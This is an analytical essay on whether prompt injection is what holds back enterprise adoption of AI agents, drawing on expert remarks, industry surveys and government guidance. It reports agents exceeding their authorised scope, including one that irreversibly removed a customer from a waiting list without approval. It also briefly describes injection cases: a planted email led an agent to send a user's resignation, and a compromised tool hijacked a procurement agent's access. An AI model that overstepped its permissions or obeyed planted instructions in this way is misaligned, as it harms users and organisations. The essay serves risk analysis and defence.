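A company may decide not to use an agent at all if it finds the safe version too limited. Some experts think this is the main thing holding agents back. Zico Kolter, head of the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, has stated that view most clearly. In *Fireside Chat with Zico Kolter* (9 February 2025), a recorded conversation with the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris, he called prompt injection "the single blocker to a widespread adoption of agents". Willison had called it "an enormous roadblock" in 2023, but Kolter's wording is stronger because it rules out other obstacles.

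Kolter gave his own email as an example. He wanted an AI system to read and answer it, but couldn't allow this because a stranger could send a message telling the system to give out university acceptance letters. He argued that companies would not use an agent that usually worked well but occasionally published their private financial statements, so they had a clear business reason to get the problem fixed.

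This was Kolter's opinion about companies, and he offered no data on what they were buying. He also expected the obstacle to shrink. He said that nobody knew how to fix prompt injection yet, but that developers had made "a ton of progress" on robustness. He saw prompt injection as the earliest risk, and thought that malicious use of AI and loss of control over it would come later and could do far more harm.

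Kolter has interests on both sides. He sits on the board of OpenAI, which sells agents, and he founded Gray Swan, which attacked GPT-6 Astra and the Beam model in the tests described earlier. In the conversation he said that AI developers buy Gray Swan's testing tools, while its products for making models more robust are mainly for other businesses. A company that believes prompt injection is blocking its agents is a likely customer for those products. Kolter was still on OpenAI's board in June 2026, when he appeared with Gray Swan's chief executive on *Red-Teaming after Mythos*, an episode of the Latent Space podcast.

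Taken literally, Kolter's claim means that companies will not adopt agents widely until someone fixes prompt injection. Nobody has, so the claim can be checked against what companies have done in the meantime.

### Selling agents without a solution

OpenAI no longer expects the complete solution to prompt injection that it hoped for in 2023. In *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (22 December 2025), it wrote that prompt injection, like online scams, is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'".

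Atlas is a browser with an agent mode, in which ChatGPT reads pages, clicks and types on the user's behalf. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train another model to attack this agent, so the attacker learned from its successes and failures. In one attack it found, a planted email made the agent send the user's resignation to the chief executive, when the user had only asked for an out-of-office reply. OpenAI used such attacks to train a more resistant version of the agent, which it released to all Atlas users.

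OpenAI wants people to trust the agent as they would "a highly competent, security-aware colleague or friend". This is a lower standard than the guarantee Willison wanted, but probably closer to what most buyers need, since companies already employ people who sometimes fall for scams. The comparison is too generous in one respect, because text that works on one copy of an agent may work on every other copy, while employees may not all fall for the same trick.

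OpenAI also advised users to keep the agent logged out of websites when the task allows, to check carefully what they approve, and to avoid broad requests such as reviewing their emails and taking whatever action is needed. Handling such requests is much of what a business wants an agent for. Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas*, wrote in Fortune that OpenAI's admission raised questions about whether agents can ever operate safely across the open web. If OpenAI's forecast and Kolter's claim were both literally true, agents would never become widespread.

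Schneier was harsher in August 2025, in remarks that Willison (2025) quoted. He said that no agentic AI system was secure against these attacks, and called them an existential problem that "most people developing these technologies are just pretending isn't there". His warning is also evidence against the idea that the attacks were blocking adoption, because developers who were ignoring the problem were not letting it stop them.

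In a June 2026 talk, Fogel, the Pillar Security researcher and OWASP contributor, warned that prompt injection could hamper the development of AI, but also said that "most organizations are deploying agents faster than they can govern them", according to Infosecurity Magazine. Both can be true if prompt injection is mainly an obstacle to deploying agents safely. Fogel added that lists of approved commands can backfire, as one did in Snowflake's agent. He urged companies to focus on detecting and containing a hijacked agent quickly, using short-lived credentials and automatic ways to stop it. Infosecurity Europe, which hosted the talk, also had a session on how Lloyds secures its agents, so at least one large financial company was working out how to use them despite the risk.

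### What the surveys asked

A survey could test Kolter's claim by asking companies what keeps them from using agents and listing prompt injection as a possible answer. But the best-known results from 2026 come from broader questions.

PwC's *2027 Global Digital Trust Insights* (2026) reports the consulting firm's yearly cybersecurity survey. Enterprise Management Associates (EMA), a research firm, carried out another survey for the security vendor Cequence, and TechInformed quotes its main finding. 24x7's *Cybersecurity Concerns Slow AI Agent Adoption, Report Finds* covers a third, by Apono, which sells access-management software. Cisco's undated *Agentic AI Infographic* summarises a fourth.

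| Survey | Sponsor | Who answered | Subject of the question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PwC | PwC | 3,934 business and technology leaders in 71 countries, May to July 2026 | Threats they felt least prepared for | 50% of security leaders named attacks on AI systems |
| EMA | Cequence | 202 IT and security leaders at organisations with at least 1,000 employees | Whether an agent had acted "outside its intended scope or authorized access" | 65% said yes |
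| Apono | Apono | Cybersecurity leaders | Whether security and data concerns had slowed agent projects, added reviews or reduced their scope | 98% said yes |
| Cisco | Cisco | Organisations at every stage, including some with no plans for agents | Security concerns about agents | "Agents being tricked" was on the list but not in the top three |

The option on Cisco's list closest to prompt injection is "agents being tricked". It presumably includes prompt injection, though it could also include an agent misled by an ordinary lie. Respondents' top three concerns were access control, data exfiltration, and the autonomy and behaviour of agents. Some who chose data exfiltration may have been thinking of prompt injection, which can cause it.

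PwC asked about preparedness, and a company can feel unprepared for an attack and still deploy agents. Attacks on AI systems came well ahead of threats to cloud services (40%), breaches at suppliers (34%) and ransomware (33%), so security leaders take them seriously. But this category includes methods other than prompt injection, such as data poisoning, in which someone corrupts the data a model learns from. The worry also seems to increase spending. In the same survey, 84% of security and finance leaders expected larger security budgets, and 58% of security leaders put AI among their top priorities for that spending.

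EMA's 65% includes agents that went wrong without any attacker. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), a government security agency, described such a case in August. An agent trying to fulfil its user's request removed another customer from a waiting list without the user's approval, and couldn't reverse the action. There was no planted instruction, and the agency attributed the action to the way the agent pursued its goal. The 65% also combines the 29% of organisations where the agent's behaviour had a measurable impact with the 36% that caught the problem before it did material harm.

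Apono's 98% figure, which looks like the strongest evidence that security is slowing adoption, includes any company that merely added a review step to a project that went ahead on time. It doesn't show how many projects stopped, and it covers every kind of security and data concern. Apono also has a commercial reason to emphasise these concerns.

### Agents that companies don't buy

Companies might respond to prompt injection by not buying agents, by buying them but restricting what they do, or by deploying them and accepting the risk. Kolter's word "blocker" best fits the first response.

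The most direct evidence of companies giving up on agents comes from EMA research. *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that companies had ended or indefinitely paused 30% of their agent pilots, and that security concerns were a major factor in 48.5% of stalls. Cequence Security's *New Cequence & EMA Research* puts the first figure at 31%. If both percentages count pilots, security helped to stop about 15% of all pilots. But 98 of the 202 respondents would also be 48.5%, so the second figure may instead be the share of leaders who named security. Either way, security may not have been the deciding factor, and prompt injection would be only one of the security concerns.

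EMA surveyed only organisations that were deploying or evaluating agents, so it missed any that had already ruled out agents over security concerns. Cisco's infographic includes organisations with no plans for agents, about 15% of the total, but doesn't give their reasons.

*5 Survey Takeaways About Agentic AI Risk Management*, from ASIS International, an association for security professionals, covers research that Ponemon published in March 2026. Only 38% of respondents said their organisations had adopted agents, 15% fully and 23% partially, and 43% said they lacked proper risk and security controls for them. ASIS International concludes that concerns about risk management are delaying deployment. This is plausible, but a company can deploy agents without the right controls.

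Other obstacles may matter as much. PwC Ireland's *Irish firms weigh up risks posed by AI* reports that four in ten Irish organisations named data issues as the top barrier in a survey published in November 2025. An agent working from incomplete or contradictory records will make mistakes even if nobody attacks it. Only 7% of the organisations highly trusted agents across several business functions.

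Agents also have to be worth the money. In the same Irish survey, 53% of firms reported productivity gains from agents, but only 38% saw cost savings. A company could easily abandon an agent that did useful work but didn't reduce its costs, and safeguards would make this more likely because they require extra tokens and staff time.

In PwC's global survey, reliability was the leading barrier to giving AI agents more autonomy in security operations, such as removing malware or quarantining suspicious emails. Of the respondents, 55% put the reliability and maturity of the technology among their top three barriers, and 46% included accountability and explaining the AI's decisions. Of the chief information security officers, 44% named a shortage of staff with the skills to oversee AI. Muncaster (2026), in *AI Threats Top Cybersecurity Preparedness Gap, PwC Finds*, leaves out the limit to security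 operations and presents reliability as a barrier to "broader adoption of agents". PwC's result doesn't support that, because a company may be much more cautious about an agent that can shut down its systems than about one that drafts reports.

Docker, whose software many developers use to package and run programs, found that 45% of organisations said their biggest challenge was making sure tools were "secure, trusted, and enterprise-ready". That answer combines at least three problems. More than a third also had trouble coordinating several tools, which has little to do with attackers.

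Some of these other obstacles overlap with prompt injection. A manager who doubts that an agent is reliable may be thinking partly of attacks through strangers' emails, and a company that worries about permissions is worrying about what a hijacked agent could reach. The surveys may therefore understate the importance of prompt injection as well as overstate it. Still, they make it hard to believe that prompt injection is the only obstacle, since bad data and a lack of savings would remain even if every model resisted every attack.

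### Agents that companies buy but restrict

There is better evidence that companies limit what agents may do. The Paypers' *CSA survey finds 82% of enterprises have unknown AI agents* describes a survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body. In it, 53% of organisations let agents act alone on low-risk tasks but required a person to review riskier actions. Another 24% kept a person involved in most tasks, and only 13% reported fully autonomous agents. This appears to be a survey that the Cloud Security Alliance says Token Security commissioned.

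PwC found similar caution about AI agents in cyber defence. Only 22% of organisations would let agents carry out defensive actions without human approval, while 38% would allow partial autonomy and 36% would prefer people to lead. Where an outcome has to be correct every time, PwC advises first putting the agent's output through a check that the agent can't influence.

These restrictions match official advice. On 1 May 2026 CISA (2026), the US government's cybersecurity agency, announced joint guidance with the US National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agencies of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK. In the guidance, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026), the agencies tell organisations to use agents only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks" and never to give them broad or unrestricted access. They also suggest considering other ways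 to handle repetitive work, including dropping low-value processes, because these may carry less risk than an agent.

The agencies divide the dangers into five groups:

- **Privilege:** an agent has more access than its job requires, or someone steals its identity.
- **Design and configuration:** a company connects components it hasn't checked, or checks permissions only when the system starts.
- **Behaviour:** an agent pursues its goal in a harmful way, or an attacker manipulates it.
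- **Structure:** an error or attack spreads between connected agents and tools.
- **Accountability:** nobody can work out which agent or decision caused a bad result.

The agencies mention prompt injection several times in the guidance but don't give it its own group. They describe a phishing email that makes an email-monitoring agent download malware, and warn that web searches can bring planted instructions into an agent's input. They recommend filters against injection, but say that controls on inputs can only partially reduce many common risks. Most of their advice would make sense even without prompt injection, because it is also meant to guard against mistakes, stolen credentials and badly chosen permissions.

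One of the agencies' examples closely resembles the invoice workflow. An organisation gives a procurement agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews those permissions only once. An attacker compromises a minor tool that the agent uses, gains the agent's privileges, and can then change contracts and approve payments. The logs look legitimate because a trusted agent performed every action. The agencies call this a confused deputy problem and treat it as a case of excessive privilege. The attacker in this example gets in through a compromised tool, but a planted instruction could exploit the same access.

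A strict reading of the guidance would rule out most of the manufacturer's plan, because suppliers' bank details are sensitive and a payment to a criminal can be hard to recover. The agencies also say that a person should approve high-impact actions in advance, and that the system's designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval. This seems to leave room for an agent that drafts payments for a clerk to approve. The phrase "low-risk and non-sensitive" is less helpful, because the agencies don't specify which sums of money or kinds of record it covers.

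The agencies recommend starting with clearly defined, low-risk tasks and giving agents more access and independence only as a company gains experience. They advise organisations to prioritise resilience, reversibility and containment over efficiency until security practices and testing methods mature. A company that follows this advice will still buy agents, but it will get less work out of them. Some of that loss is due to prompt injection and some to unreliable agents, but the guidance gives no way to tell how much is due to each.

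The guidance has no legal force of its own. Its introduction acknowledges that agents increasingly operate in critical infrastructure and defence, including in support of mission-critical work. The agencies were therefore recommending low-risk uses when some organisations had already deployed agents in much riskier ones.

### Agents that companies deploy anyway

Estimates of how many companies use agents vary widely. In the EMA survey, 46% of organisations were scaling agents across several departments and production workflows. A Cloud Security Alliance survey found that 40% had agents in production, 31% were running pilots or tests, and 19% planned to deploy them within a year. Cisco found that 85% were experimenting with or adopting agents but only 5% had reached production. In PwC Ireland's survey, 9% reported broad adoption.

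The differences are partly due to who answered and what counted as adoption. EMA's sample excluded companies with no interest in agents, which raises its figure. A company with one agent sorting support tickets could report an agent "in production" without having adopted agents broadly. Cisco's undated figures may also be older than the others.

Cisco's numbers are the closest fit to Kolter's claim, since many companies are trying agents and few rely on them. But the same pattern would appear if agents were unreliable or saved too little money. The higher figures are much harder to reconcile with a single problem blocking adoption. If 40% of organisations have agents in production while prompt injection remains unsolved, it hasn't stopped those organisations from deploying them.

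Some of these companies have presumably weighed the risk and accepted it, but others seem not to know how much they have taken on. In the EMA survey, 94% of leaders were at least somewhat confident that their agents had no more access than they needed, but only 32.7% gave agents the minimum access for the job. About 47% had no reliable list of their agents. The Cloud Security Alliance survey found unknown agents at 82% of enterprises, which can't have weighed the risk of agents they didn't know they had.

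Companies also differ in what they do when an agent exceeds its limits. In the same Cloud Security Alliance survey, 38% required human approval, 24% required a record of the action, and only 11% blocked it automatically. A record may help an investigator after a hijacked agent has sent money to a criminal, but it won't stop the payment. EMA likewise found that only 32.2% could automatically detect and contain an out-of-scope action within minutes, while 54.5% needed hours and manual work, which may be too slow for a fraudulent bank transfer.

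Abandoned projects can still leave a risk behind. According to Mascellino, many of the stalled pilots in the EMA survey had credentials and access to live systems that nobody cleaned up. A company may think it has decided against an agent while the agent's credentials still work, and an intruder could use them even if the agent never runs again.

It is also unclear who would be responsible for the damage. When PwC asked chief executives and security and risk leaders who was accountable for AI in their organisations, the most common answers were the technology function (29%), a dedicated AI leader or team (26%) and the security function (17%). If nobody is clearly responsible for the risk, one department can deploy an agent and leave another to deal with the consequences. Unclear responsibility might delay deployment at a cautious company, but it could make deployment easier at a less cautious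 one, because nobody has the job of refusing.

Companies that sell agents face the same uncertainty. In September 2026, Reuters' *Anthropic Says Rogue AI Agents Pose Uncertain Legal Risk For Company* (2026) reported that Anthropic had warned of legal risk from its agents as it prepared to go public. According to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Flags 'Significant & Unpredictable' Legal Risk From Autonomous AI Agents*, the company could face large and unpredictable claims if its agents cause harm while acting for users. Anthropic also said it was unclear who is liable and how far its contracts would protect it.

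Anthropic's public filing of 26 October went further. Associated Press' *Risks Spelled Out for Anthropic Investors Include Possible Harms From Runaway AI* (2026) reports that 93 of the filing's 335 pages covered risks to investors. One risk is that systems acting with less human oversight could "take harmful actions independently and at scale without human intervention". *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the filing also mentions risks to humanity's existence.

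These disclosures are weak evidence about prompt injection, because the warnings about autonomous agents would apply whether an attacker redirected the agent or it made a mistake. A prospectus also has to cover risks that may never happen, and it describes the seller's worries rather than customers' reasons for hesitating. But the uncertainty about liability matters to customers too. A company that lets an agent release payments should check beforehand whether its contract or insurance would cover a payment that a stranger's email had redirected.
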